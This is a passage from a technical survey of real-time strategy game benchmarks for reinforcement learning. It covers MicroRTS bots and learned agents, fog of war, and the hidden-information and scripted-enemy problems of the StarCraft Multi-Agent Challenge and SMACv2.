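- LightRush has one worker gather resources until it can afford a barracks. From then on it trains light units and sends each one straight at the nearest enemy.

Unit costs explain the difference between WorkerRush and LightRush. For 2 resources, a player can buy either two workers, with a combined 2 hit points and 2 damage, or one light unit with 4 hit points and 2 damage. The light unit is better value, but LightRush must first spend 5 resources on a barracks, while WorkerRush can spend those 5 on five more workers to attack with. If the bases are close together, those workers may arrive before the first light unit is ready.

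CoacAI, which won in 2020, is also a script, with a longer set of hand-written rules for the economy, production and combat. LightRush came sixth that year and WorkerRush eighth. But when Leenders and colleagues had CoacAI play WorkerRush on a standard 16×16 map, CoacAI lost all ten games as the first player and won all ten as the second. Most of the bots are deterministic, so repeated games between two of them can be identical.

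Other entrants choose their actions by searching. Monte Carlo tree search, which Tian and colleagues also tried in Mini-RTS, can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible joint actions in 100 milliseconds. The plain version, NaiveMCTS, finished ninth in 2020, one place below WorkerRush. Droplet, which finished third in 2019, spends most of its search on actions suggested by scripts. It therefore plays roughly like a script but can depart from the scripts when it finds a better action in simulation. Its games also differ from one another from the first tick.

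These bots still serve as benchmarks. The 2026 MicroRTS LLM Competition scores language models against six reference bots, including WorkerRush, LightRush and CoacAI.

### From 50 million actions to 301 outputs

Gym-μRTS, which Huang and colleagues released in 2021, connects the game to standard learning software. The agent receives the map as 27 layers of zeros and ones. For each cell, five layers encode the hit points, five the resources, three the owner, eight the unit type and six the current action. A 16×16 map is therefore represented by 6,912 numbers.

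The agent's orders were the harder problem. An order to a single unit has eight components:

- the cell of the unit that should act
- the type of action (nothing, move, harvest, return, produce or attack)
- four separate directions, for moving, harvesting, returning and producing
- the type of unit to produce
- the target of an attack, within a 7×7 window

To send the worker in column 3, row 2 one cell south, the agent outputs the worker's cell, "move" and "south". The engine ignores the other five components. A network with one output for every combination would need, by Huang and colleagues' count, about 50 million outputs. They had the network choose each component separately, so that the probability of the whole order is a product:

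$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{d} \pi(a^{d} \mid s)$$

Here $a^d$ is component $d$ of the order $a$. The network now needs one output for each option within each component, so the number of outputs is the sum of the option counts rather than their product. Huang and colleagues report 301 outputs. Their own formulas give about 116 million combinations and 333 outputs for this map, an even larger saving. Choosing the components independently loses little here because each type of action has its own direction. The network can assign a high probability to "north" for moving and "east" for harvesting without one choice affecting the other.

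The player has to command all of its units at once, and Huang and colleagues tried two methods for this. In unit action simulation, the network gives one unit an order, receives a simulated position in which that order has been issued, and repeats this until every unit has an order. In GridNet, the network produces an order for every cell of the map in a single pass, and the engine discards orders for cells that don't contain one of the player's units. Their best agent using unit action simulation won 91% of its test games, and their best using GridNet won 89%. Goodfriend chose GridNet, as did Leenders and colleagues. It is simpler to program and easier to combine with self-play.

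Even after the split, most orders are illegal or pointless. If a player has one base and one worker on a map of 256 cells, a randomly chosen cell contains one of them less than 1% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore used invalid action masking. The engine lists the legal options, and the program gives every other option a very large negative score, which reduces its probability to zero. According to Goodfriend's summary of their results, agents with the mask won 82% of games and agents without it won none. Masking only the action type made little difference. Huang and colleagues count the mask as human knowledge built into their agents, since the agents don't have to learn the rules by trial and error.

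### A reward for more than winning

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps and limits how far each update can move it. Huang and colleagues set the shaped reward by hand, with very little tuning:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Win / draw / loss | +10 / 0 / −10 |
| Harvesting one resource | +1 |
| Producing a worker | +1 |
| Constructing a building | +0.2 |
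| Producing a soldier | +4 |
| Each valid attack order | +1 |

Three soldiers earn the agent 12 points, more than the 10 for a win. The agent also gets the point for an attack when it gives the order, before anything has been hit. Discounting further favors these intermediate rewards. Each decision of delay reduces a reward by 1%, so a win 500 decisions away is worth $10 \times 0.99^{500}$, or about 0.07, while a soldier ordered now is worth 4. In the opening, the agent therefore learns almost entirely from the intermediate rewards, which works as long as harvesting and building soldiers lead to wins.

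Agents' shaped rewards often didn't match their results in games. Huang and colleagues trained four agents in each setting, with different random seeds. In almost all their experiments, the four reached nearly the same shaped reward, but their records of wins and losses could differ drastically. The GridNet agents, for example, earned a much higher shaped reward than the agents that used unit action simulation, but their results in games were about the same. The GridNet agents built more barracks and soldiers and learned to harvest with three workers, which the researchers hadn't seen any existing bot do.

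Goodfriend later used the intermediate rewards mostly at the start of training and gradually replaced them with a reward based only on winning and losing. That seems the better approach, because an agent that never wins learns nothing from a reward for winning, but once it wins some of its games it no longer needs rewards for gathering resources.

### 91% against thirteen bots

Huang and colleagues first trained their agents only against CoacAI, on one 16×16 map and always starting from the top left corner. These agents often lost to WorkerRush, which had placed eighth in the contest CoacAI won. Agents trained against one Mini-RTS script had similarly failed against the other. Training against a champion alone evidently works no better, because an agent that has learned to beat it may never have faced a crude early attack.

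The agents then trained against a mix of opponents. Of the 24 parallel games, 18 were against CoacAI and two each against WorkerRush, LightRush and RandomBiasedAI, which picks actions at random but favors attacking and harvesting. The mix helped the GridNet agents a good deal and the other agents somewhat less.

The researchers tested the best of the four agents in each setting by having it play 100 games against each of 13 bots. The strongest agent won 91% of its games after training for 63 hours on one graphics card and three processor cores, far less computing power than AlphaStar used. However, the 13 bots include Random, RandomBiasedAI and PassiveAI, and if the agent won every game against those three, it won about 88% against the other ten. It had also played against four of the 13 in training.

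The agent struggled most against Droplet, which attacks early with workers. In the games Droplet won, it usually destroyed the agent's first barracks. Other bots rarely did that, so the agent had little experience of losing one. It kept trying to rebuild until it had no resources left, and Droplet then outproduced it. In the games where its barracks survived, the agent usually won. Training against Droplet might have fixed this, but Droplet searches before every move, which would have slowed training badly. This problem biases training pools towards scripts, which take little compute to run.

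The agent depended even more on the map than on its opponents. Leenders and colleagues tried the released GridNet agent on two other 16×16 maps, where the bases are in slightly different places. It lost every game, even against RandomBiasedAI, which won only 1% of its games against the whole field.

### RAISocketAI and the 2023 contest

Scripted bots won most of the early MicroRTS competitions. In 2023, Goodfriend's RAISocketAI became the first winner trained by deep reinforcement learning. It trained on ten maps for 70 days of GPU time, compared with less than three days for Huang and colleagues' agent.

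Goodfriend first trained an agent by self-play on the five smaller public maps. It won 91% of its games against the bots Huang and colleagues had used, the same overall win rate they had reported. But it beat CoacAI in only 20% of games, while their best agent had beaten CoacAI nearly every time. The difference isn't visible in the overall win rate because that rate averages results against many bots.

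Beating CoacAI matters more in a contest than beating weak bots, so Goodfriend trained RAISocketAI further, with half of its games against CoacAI and, later, Mayari, the 2021 champion. By the end it won 98% of its games overall and about 90% against each of those two. This was sensible preparation for a tournament, but the results against CoacAI and Mayari don't measure how well RAISocketAI would play against a strong bot it had not trained against.

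RAISocketAI also needed preparation for particular maps. On a 32×32 map that it had not trained on, it won less than 10% of its games, and special training raised this above 90%. It therefore has seven networks and picks one according to the map and the speed of the computer. The main network would have been too slow for the 100-millisecond limit on the largest maps, so Goodfriend trained smaller networks for them in the time that was left. These smaller networks, which Goodfriend calls "policies of last resort", won about 40% of their games and never beat CoacAI or Mayari.

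*Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces* (Moraes and Lelis, 2024) describes a system that writes scripts for playing MicroRTS. It starts with a random program in a small language that has loops over the player's units and commands such as "harvest". It tries a thousand variations, keeps the best and repeats. Many variations swap in pieces of earlier programs that are known to behave differently. The programs improve by playing against each other, so they don't face the contest winners until the test.

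RAISocketAI had trained on two of the test maps. On the 64×64 map, these programs scored 100% against it, though it was probably playing with a fallback network. On the 9×8 map they scored 41%, counting draws as half a win. Moraes and Lelis attribute the lower score to the language the programs are written in, which can express which units to build but not the fine control of units in combat, where the neural network is strong. The programs also scored between 60% and 100% on four other maps, but these results are weaker evidence because RAISocketAI had never trained on those maps, while Moraes and Lelis had searched for a new program for each. The results therefore don't establish that either method plays MicroRTS better overall.

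### Two agents with nearly the same record

Leenders and colleagues (October 2026) made the most thorough comparison so far. They trained two agents with the same basic network, number of steps and schedule of opponents. One was a plain PPO agent. The other also received a four-part command that specified what to do with the economy, which soldiers to build, how to position them and how to use the workers. During training, it earned extra rewards for carrying out its commands. A separate program chose the commands based on the opponent's behaviour so far.

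Each agent then played 100 games against each of twelve bots. The win rates leave out the few draws.

| Opponent | Kind | Met in training? | Plain agent | Command agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI, 2023 champion | learned | no | 1.0% | 34.4% |
| TMA, 2024 champion | script | yes | 100% | 95.0% |
| Gym-μRTS GridNet agent | learned | yes | 61.2% | 92.9% |
| ObiBotKenobi | script | no | 54.5% | 97.0% |
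| Mayari, 2021 champion | script | yes | 100% | 98.0% |
| CoacAI, 2020 champion | script | yes | 98.0% | 100% |
| Droplet | search | no | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Aggrobot | script | no | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Four rush scripts | script | two of four | 98–100% | 97–100% |
| The other agent | learned | no | 3.0% | 97.0% |

Both agents win at least 95% of their games against nine of the twelve bots, including three champions and a search-based bot, so their scores against those nine are too close to show which agent is stronger. When the two agents played each other, the command agent won 97 of 100 games. Both had trained only as the first player, and one had to play as the second player in this match, which may account for part of the gap.

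The plain agent also did better against a stronger bot than against a weaker one. Leenders and colleagues had the bots play each other on these maps, and TMA ranked second and ObiBotKenobi fourth. The plain agent won every game against TMA, which it had trained against, but little more than half its games against ObiBotKenobi, which it had never played.

The agent won all 100 games against TMA, 99 of them by rushing with its workers and destroying TMA's barracks at tick 405 and base at tick 425. The 100 games contain only six distinct sequences of play, so they are much weaker evidence than 100 different games would be. The agent played the same way against RAISocketAI and lost 98 games.

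Leenders and colleagues attribute the command agent's better results to its training with commands. They tested whether adapting to each opponent explained the improvement and found that it didn't. The agent built light units against nearly every opponent, and its commands for positioning and for workers had no measurable effect on its behavior, even though it had met its training targets for following them. Replacing the command-choosing program with one fixed set of commands per opponent didn't change the results significantly.

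Adapting to each opponent would have gained the agent little on this MicroRTS map, even if it had known exactly who the opponent was. The agent averaged 92.1% with the best single set of commands for all opponents and 95.4% with the best set for each opponent on the same games. The gain was no longer measurable when the researchers chose the commands on one half of the games and scored them on the other. The only clear exception was CoacAI, against which the agent won every game with ranged soldiers and lost every game with heavy ones. In the 2019 MiniRTS, by contrast, knowing the enemy's army helped a great deal.

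The plain agent did vary its army, building mostly ranged units against ObiBotKenobi and the Gym-μRTS agent, the two bots that beat it most often after RAISocketAI. The command agent scored only 11% and 25% against those two when it had to build ranged units, so the plain agent had probably learned to adapt its army to its opponents but chose the wrong units.

These results come from one training run per method, on one map that both agents had trained on. Leenders and colleagues state that their significance tests cover only these two finished agents, not the methods used to train them. This limitation is serious because Huang and colleagues had obtained agents of very different strength from four runs of the same method. The gap between the two agents is real, but another pair of runs might have produced a smaller gap or none.

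### Most of this work switches the fog off

Nearly all the learned MicroRTS agents described so far could see the whole map. Huang and Ontañón turned off both fog and randomness in every experiment in their 2019 harvesting study. Huang and colleagues left both out of their 2021 paper and named fog as future work. The 2023 contest that RAISocketAI won had no fog. Leenders and colleagues ran their games with full visibility, although their command-choosing program works from what they call scouting evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe the full state as available to both players, and Moraes and Lelis model the agent as observing the state. Cui and colleagues, who used language models to direct hand-written skills, do not mention fog.

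The contest encouraged this. It had a separate track with fog from 2017 to 2019 and again in 2020, but by 2024 only the fully visible, deterministic track remained because too few people had entered the others. The results above are therefore evidence about running an economy and controlling units against an opponent who moves at the same time. They don't test scouting or remembering what a scout has seen.

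Some MicroRTS work does deal with fog of war. Fog increases the number of games an agent must play to learn, and Manandhar and Banerjee try to reduce that number in *Reinforcement actor-critic learning as a rehearsal in MicroRTS*. Some programmers also wrote bots for the fog track.

### How microPhantom guesses the hidden army

Florian Richoux wrote microPhantom for the 2020 fog track. Its predecessor, POAdaptive, had won the track in 2018 and 2019, against fields of seven and six bots, of which four were baselines. microPhantom doesn't learn and follows hand-written rules for most decisions, but it uses a more elaborate method to choose which soldiers to build against an army it can only partly see.

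It begins by estimating what kind of soldier the enemy is likely to have. For each type $t$,

$$P(t) = \frac{1 + 2\,\mathrm{obs}(t) + \mathrm{past}(t)}{\mathrm{total}}$$

Here obs is the number of soldiers of a given type in view, past is the number seen earlier that are now out of view and not known to be dead, and total is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose microPhantom can see two light units and saw one heavy unit earlier. The numerators are 5 for light, 2 for heavy and 1 for ranged, so the next unseen soldier is light with probability 5/8. Soldiers in view count double so that the estimate changes quickly when the enemy changes plan.

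Next, the bot works out how many enemy soldiers could be hidden. It uses the enemy's workers, their speed and the distance to the resources to estimate how much the enemy has harvested, assuming that the enemy's base is laid out like its own. It then subtracts the cost of the necessary buildings and of every enemy unit it has seen or destroyed. If 6 resources are unaccounted for and each soldier costs 2, there may be three soldiers in the fog. The bot draws their types at random from the probabilities above and adds them to the soldiers in view. Repeating the draw gives many possible enemy armies.

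A solver then looks for the best purchase that the bot can afford. It scores each option against the sampled armies, using the results of test battles between the unit types, with a heavy penalty for leaving any enemy type uncountered. To combine the scores, Richoux uses rank-dependent utility, a formula from decision theory. With the $k$ scores in order from the worst, $u_1$, to the best, $u_k$,

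$$\mathrm{RDU} = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{k} (u_i - u_{i-1})\;\phi\!\left(\frac{k-i+1}{k}\right)$$

To value a purchase, the bot starts with the worst possible score and adds each further improvement, weighted by its probability after adjustment by the function $\phi$. If $\phi$ leaves probabilities unchanged, the result is the ordinary average. A pessimistic $\phi$ shrinks the probability of a good outcome. If a purchase is equally likely to score 0 or 10, the average is 5, but Richoux's pessimistic function gives about 0.5, so the bot would prefer a purchase that always scores 1. microPhantom starts neutral, becomes optimistic when it has destroyed clearly more than it has lost, and becomes pessimistic when it has lost clearly more than it has destroyed.

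Richoux tested microPhantom under fog of war against POLightRush, the strongest baseline of the two earlier contests. He also tested an otherwise identical version that chose its soldiers at random. On six basic maps, with 100 games on each, microPhantom scored 73.25 out of 100 and the random version scored 61.75. On the eight public contest maps, the scores were 76.00 and 64.87. Reasoning about the hidden army therefore raised the score by about 11 points.

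Ordinary scripting raised the score more. POAdaptive with random soldiers had scored 40 against an easier version of POLightRush on the same basic maps. Richoux attributes the rise to 61.75 to new hand-written rules, such as building another barracks when resources pile up.

The choice of opponent also makes the 11 points hard to interpret. If POLightRush sticks to light units, as its name suggests, heavy units are the right choice in every game, and a bot can build them without estimating the hidden army. Richoux did not compare microPhantom with a version that always builds heavy units, which might have done just as well.

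## The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge and whether its hidden information matters

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) has hidden information, which most MicroRTS researchers switch off, but lacks MicroRTS's economy. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a set of small StarCraft II battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. It became perhaps the most popular test for teams of cooperating agents. In 2022, a group that included three of SMAC's creators showed that on several maps a team can win about as often without observing the battle at all.

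### One learner per unit

Between 2 and 27 agents fight an enemy squad run by the game's built-in AI. Each agent sees only a circle of radius 9 around its own unit. For every living unit inside the circle, it receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and type. It also sees the latest actions of teammates in the circle and some features of the terrain. A teammate outside the circle looks the same as a dead one.

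An agent can stop, move in one of four directions or attack a chosen enemy within a distance of 6. Samvelyan and colleagues switched off the game's automatic return fire for the learning team, so its agents have to learn to shoot back.

The team wins by killing every enemy before a time limit. All agents share one reward, which makes the task a Dec-POMDP. By default they earn points for damage, kills and victory. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard values as 10 for a kill and 200 for a win.

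The challenge has 14 maps. On some the armies are equal, on others the enemy has more units, and a few require a particular trick. On the map 3s_vs_5z, three stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five zealots, which fight hand to hand and are strong against stalkers. The stalkers can win only by kiting, which means retreating so that the zealots give chase and shooting them as they follow. To check how difficult the maps were, Samvelyan and colleagues wrote a simple script that ignores the limits on sight and sends the whole team to attack the nearest enemy. It did rather poorly, so the maps require more than concentrated fire.

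Before SMAC, researchers mostly made up their own toy problems, sometimes tuned to the method they were proposing. Samvelyan and colleagues offered a common set of maps, rules for reporting results and free training software that included several algorithms. They also argued that cooperative tasks avoid the need to choose which opponents to test against. But SMAC still makes that choice by having every team face the same built-in AI.

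### Training together, acting apart

SMAC's rules follow a scheme called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm may use the full state of the battle and everything the agents have seen. In test games, each agent must act only on its own history of observations and actions.

QMIX, the strongest method in the 2019 tests, shows how this works. Each agent $i$ has a network that gives every available action a score $Q_i$. A second network, which sees the full state, combines the scores of the chosen actions into a value for the whole team, $Q_{tot}$, under the condition

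$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

Raising one agent's score can then never lower the team's value, so the team gets the best joint action when each agent picks its own highest-scoring action. Five agents with ten actions each compare 50 scores in total instead of 100,000 joint actions. The second network is needed only for training.

The other common method is MAPPO, a version of the PPO algorithm used in MicroRTS. Each agent has its own policy, and during training a shared network given the full state estimates how well the battle is going. IPPO is a simpler variant in which each agent's estimate uses only what that agent has observed.

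In 2019, QMIX won more than 95% of its games on the five easiest maps but made meaningful progress on only two of the five hardest. By 2022, improved versions of QMIX and MAPPO won nearly every game on most maps. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether these gains had an explanation other than better coordination under limited sight.

### When a memorised sequence is enough

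Each SMAC map starts every game with the same units in the same places. Suppose the game is also fully predictable, so that the joint action $\vec{a}_t$ in state $s_t$ always leads to the same next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \vec{a}_t), \qquad s_0 \text{ fixed}$$

The enemy's script is part of $f$, since a fixed opponent is part of the environment. If a team chooses its actions without randomness, every game it plays is identical. You could record each agent's actions and replay them in order, without giving the agents any observations, and get the same result.

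A policy of this kind, which chooses actions based only on the time step, is called open-loop, while a closed-loop policy also uses its observations. In a fully predictable game, the best open-loop team does as well as the best closed-loop team. Finding the right list of actions may still be hard, but hidden information does not limit how well the team can play.

SMAC is not perfectly predictable, so Ellis and colleagues measured how far open-loop play could get:

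1. They trained teams with MAPPO that received the usual SMAC observations plus the number of the current time step.
2. They trained other teams that received only the time step and each agent's identity number. The estimating network still saw the full state during training, as usual.
3. They compared the win rates over three training runs.
4. On maps that the open-loop MAPPO teams had not completely solved, they repeated the experiment with QMIX.

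| Map | Learning team | Enemy | Open-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | the same | as good as closed-loop |
| 3s5z | 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | the same | as good as closed-loop |
| 1c3s5z | 1 colossus, 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | the same | as good as closed-loop |
| bane_vs_bane | 20 zerglings, 4 banelings | the same | as good as closed-loop |
| 8m_vs_9m | 8 marines | 9 marines | high win rate, but well below closed-loop |
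| 27m_vs_30m | 27 marines | 30 marines | high win rate, but well below closed-loop |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 colossi | 64 zerglings | MAPPO learned nothing, QMIX did well |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 marines | 6 marines | no good policy |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | 3 stalkers, 6 zealots | no good policy |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 hydralisks | 8 zealots | no good policy |
| corridor | 6 zealots | 24 zerglings | no good policy |

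Open-loop play matched closed-loop play on four maps with equal armies, but failed on four where the enemy had more units, probably because an outnumbered team has less room for error. Small random differences between games put an open-loop team slightly out of position, and it can't correct this. Ellis and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The open-loop teams still had some information about the enemy. SMAC gives every agent a list of its legal actions, and attacking an enemy is legal only when that enemy is within range. Ellis and colleagues left this list in place for both kinds of team, so an open-loop agent could learn to favour attacks at certain times, and the list would stop it from shooting at enemies out of range. This weakens the claim that the teams replayed a memorised sequence. The four maps at the top of the table are still poor tests of hidden information, since the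 agents won there without being given the positions, health or types of any unit.

### Predicting values from the clock

Ellis and colleagues also examined what QMIX had learned. They trained three ordinary QMIX teams on each map and recorded thousands of their games. They then trained a new network to predict the team values $Q_{tot}$ from the recordings, with some or all of the information about units blanked out. If the predictions stay accurate when all the unit information is blanked out, the time step alone is enough to predict the values.

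The errors were small. On corridor, the typical error was 7.8% of the average value with everything hidden and 3.7% with nothing hidden. On 5m_vs_6m, the map with the largest errors, the figures were 21% and 14%.

The value predictions are weaker evidence than the open-loop games. The recordings come from trained teams, which tend to be in similar positions at similar times, so the values are easy to guess. Even a small prediction error doesn't show that an agent could choose the better action, because the difference in value between two actions can be much smaller than the error. On the corridor map, the network predicted values to within 8%, yet no open-loop team learned to play well.

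In 2019, Samvelyan and colleagues compared QMIX agents with and without a memory, and found that memory made no difference on 3s5z but was crucial on 3s_vs_5z, the kiting map. Yet Ellis and colleagues don't list 3s_vs_5z among the maps where open-loop play failed, and the prediction error there with everything hidden was only 3.7%. The 2019 agents did not receive the time step, so they may have used memory partly to keep track of time, and not only to remember enemies they had seen.

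### Three conditions for meaningful hidden information

Random events make observations useful, but they don't guarantee that teammates need each other's information. For hidden information to be meaningful, Ellis and colleagues require that one agent observes something that

- is relevant to what a teammate should do, now or later,
- is unknown to that teammate, and
- can't be inferred from the teammate's own observations.

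Suppose an enemy squad attacks a fort through either the north or the south gate, with equal probability. A scout on a hill can see it coming. A gunner inside the walls can't, but has to turn a heavy gun towards the right gate before the squad arrives. The gunner needs to know which gate it is, doesn't know and can't work it out alone, so all three conditions hold. Without help, the gunner picks the right gate half the time. If the two have no radio, the scout might learn to signal the gate by walking towards it, provided the gunner can see the scout.

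Suppose the squad always comes through the north gate. The scout still sees something that the gunner doesn't, but the gunner can learn in training to face north. The third condition fails, and the team would do just as well without the scout. If the gun covered both gates at once, the first condition would fail.

On SMAC's equal-army maps, the enemy's approach is largely predictable. Even with more randomness, agents would rarely need to scout, because the two squads start close together and each agent sees far enough that teammates mostly see the same things. Agents also see further than they can shoot, so an agent can walk up to an enemy it sees and attack.

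Some later maps more closely resemble the example of the fort with two gates. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses SMAC-Comm, a set of maps designed to make communication important. On one map, an Overseer (a flying unit that can't attack) and ten Banelings (which explode on contact) face a single Roach.

### Random teams and starting positions

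Ellis and colleagues released SMACv2 to fix these problems. They kept the built-in AI as the enemy, though later variants such as SMAC-Hard and StarCraft+ replaced it. SMACv2 made three changes.

First, the program draws a new team for every game. Each of StarCraft's three races has two common unit types, each drawn with a probability of 45%, and a special type drawn with a probability of 10%. The Protoss race, for example, has stalkers and zealots as its common types and the powerful colossus as its special one. A team of five therefore has 21 possible line-ups. The enemy gets the same line-up, plus some extra random units on maps where its army is larger.

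Second, starting positions are random. In some games the enemy's positions mirror the team's on the other side of the map, and in others the team starts in the middle with enemies along the four diagonals.

Third, units have the sight and attack ranges of the real game, except that every attack range is at least 2. In the original SMAC, melee and ranged units all had the same sight and attack ranges.

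An open-loop version of MAPPO could not learn a good policy on any of the new maps. Ellis and colleagues repeated the prediction test on the 5-unit maps, where hiding everything added 12 to 18 percentage points to the error, compared with at most about 7 on the old maps. These results are strong evidence that agents have to observe the battle in SMACv2.

Hidden information seems to matter much less than variety in SMACv2. When Ellis and colleagues removed the random positions from the 5-unit maps, MAPPO again won nearly 100% of its games. Games with a single unit type were also easier, while the new ranges made little difference. Agents without a memory did clearly worse than agents with one, but still learned to play reasonably well. Ellis and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty is coping with many different battles, followed by working out what is hidden.

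### Only the first to see an enemy

Ellis and colleagues added a mode for testing hidden information directly, called the extended partial observability challenge. The first agent to spot an enemy sees it normally from then on. The program then makes a random draw for each teammate. With probability $p$, that teammate can also see the enemy whenever it is within sight range. Otherwise the enemy stays invisible to that teammate, even at close range. If the first spotter dies, the next agent to come near takes over its role, and the program draws again for the others.

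Ellis and colleagues recommend $p = 0$, so that only one agent at a time can see each enemy. They also removed the list of legal actions, so attacking an enemy out of range does nothing. With the list in place, the value of $p$ made little difference, probably because agents could keep trying to attack and use the list to find the enemies within range. This supports the suspicion that the list gave the open-loop teams useful information in the earlier test.

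Six agents fight five enemies in this mode. With $p = 1$, when every agent can see every enemy in range, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the maps. Their win rates were low with $p = 0$ and barely higher with $p = 0.5$.

The gap shows that the hidden information is valuable, but not how much of it a team could recover. An agent might learn to watch which enemy a teammate attacks and join in, but the best possible result at $p = 0$ is unknown. The mode is also quite unlike ordinary fog of war, since a unit can fail to see an enemy standing next to it. It tests whether teammates can share what they know, and scouting would not help much.

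### Scores since 2022

In the first tests on the ordinary SMACv2 maps, Ellis and colleagues got roughly even win rates when the armies were equal and very low ones when the enemy had more units, especially with 20 agents against 23. QMIX generally did somewhat better than MAPPO. IPPO did almost exactly as well as MAPPO, so access to the full state during training apparently helped little.

Newer methods score higher. Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, present MACA, which estimates how much of the shared reward is due to a single agent, a group of closely linked agents and the whole team. They trained MACA and MAPPO five times on each map, for 10 million steps on SMACv2 and 8 million on the old map.

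| Map | MAPPO | MACA |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 56.5% | 79.0% |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 50.5% | 74.4% |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 42.3% | 63.4% |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 53.0% | 75.8% |
| Terran, 10 against 10 | 40.0% | 75.0% |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | 39.8% | 62.9% |
| 3s5z (original SMAC) | 96.5% | 99.2% |

The new maps show a clear difference between the two methods, while 3s5z no longer does. It is hard to say how far above 79% a method could score, because some random starts may be almost impossible to win.

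Scores from different papers are not directly comparable. On the 5-unit Protoss map, MAPPO scored 47.5% in *MAGIC* (2026) but 56.5% in Zhao and Xie's tests, so the 66.5% that *MAGIC* reports for its own method is not necessarily worse than MACA's 79.0%. QMIX scored 36.8% in *MAGIC*, well below MAPPO, although Ellis and colleagues had found QMIX at least as good on most maps. Differences in tuning and training can evidently shift a score by as much as the gains reported for many new methods.

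Researchers also disagree about which score to use. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a new method earned slightly more reward than QMIX on SMACv2 but won about as often. The paper argues that reward is the better measure when the two differ, because the agents are trained to maximize it. Reward is a fair way to compare learning algorithms, but it includes points for damage and kills, and Samvelyan and colleagues named winning as the goal. Agents in MicroRTS showed a similar mismatch between shaped reward and results.

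If hidden information matters a great deal in SMACv2, agents that can send each other messages should have an advantage. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) tested such a method, which did well on the original SMAC but not on SMACv2. The result is weak evidence, because the communicating agents trained for far fewer steps than the QMIX and MAPPO agents they were compared with.

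Researchers still use the old maps. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents SMAC as a benchmark for coordination under partial observability and reports win rates of at least 85% on several easy maps. One of these is 2s3z, where open-loop teams had performed as well as any other teams.

### Doubts about SMACv2's hidden information

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) examines SMACv2-style battles in SMAX, a faster remake of SMAC that doesn't need StarCraft II. Agents with a memory clearly beat agents without one. The researchers then measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It was about 22% of the theoretical maximum between an agent's current observation and its action, and about 33% between its memory and its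 action. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, the figures were 69% and 32%.

Tessera and colleagues call SMACv2 a significant improvement but think designers could make agents depend more on what they have seen. The percentages are only a rough guide because the maximum assumes that an agent uses all ten actions equally often. An agent that mostly attacks therefore gets a low figure even if it chooses its targets carefully.

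*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), by the same researchers, tested more maps: nine SMAX versions of original SMAC maps and three in the style of SMACv2. Memory improved the agents' reward on all twelve, including 3s5z, where Samvelyan and colleagues had found no benefit in the original game. SMAX has a different engine, which may explain the discrepancy. The result doesn't show what the agents used their memory for. They could have used it to count time steps, which a network without memory can't do.

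To find out whether agents depend on what their teammates know, the researchers estimated

$$I(h^i;\, a^j \mid h^j)$$

This measures how much agent $i$'s history $h^i$ helps to predict agent $j$'s action $a^j$ when $j$'s own history $h^j$ is already known. The estimate was above the level expected by chance on six of the nine old maps and two of the three new ones (67% in both cases). Tessera and colleagues conclude that the redesign "may not have widened this gap as intended".

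The equal percentages mean little because there are only three new maps, and one more positive result would have raised their figure to 100%. The measure is also questionable because an agent in these games chooses its action from its own history alone. Once $h^j$ is fully known, a teammate's history should add almost nothing to the prediction. A positive estimate probably means that the researchers recorded $h^j$ incompletely or that the estimate was inaccurate. They warn that such estimates are biased in small samples and that the results describe the agents they trained, which may not use all the information a map offers.

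## The scripted enemy in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge and its replacements

"The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge" says that StarCraft II's built-in AI controls the enemy squad at the "very difficult" level. In 2023, however, three researchers at the University of Edinburgh found that the built-in AI probably never gives the squad orders.

### One order in the map file

Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) wrote *SMAClite*, a small open-source copy of SMAC that runs without StarCraft II. They had to reproduce the enemy, which seemed too simple for a high difficulty level when they watched it fight. They tested it on the maps corridor, 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2. In MMM2, both sides have infantry and a flying healer called a medivac.

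1. They had the learning team's units act at random and fixed the random seed, so that chance events repeated exactly.
2. They changed the AI's difficulty level and ran the battles again. The enemy behaved in the same way, and the rewards were equal to at least ten decimal places.
3. They removed the AI player from the game, so that nobody controlled the enemy units. The behaviour and the rewards still did not change.

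If the AI had redirected even one enemy unit, the damage would almost certainly have differed somewhere in those decimals. The check covers only three maps, and teams that act at random probably never reach some situations that a trained team does. But Michalski and colleagues also found that a script in each map file orders the enemy units to "attack-move" to a fixed point, usually the learning team's starting position, which explains the enemy's behaviour without any AI. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same script.

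A unit on attack-move moves towards its destination, attacks whatever it meets on the way, and guards the spot once it arrives. The order never changes during a battle. StarCraft II's own code handles details such as pathfinding and target selection. According to Deng and colleagues, each enemy unit attacks the nearest opponent it can see, with some weighting by threat, and keeps switching targets as the battle develops.

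### How teams beat an attack-move

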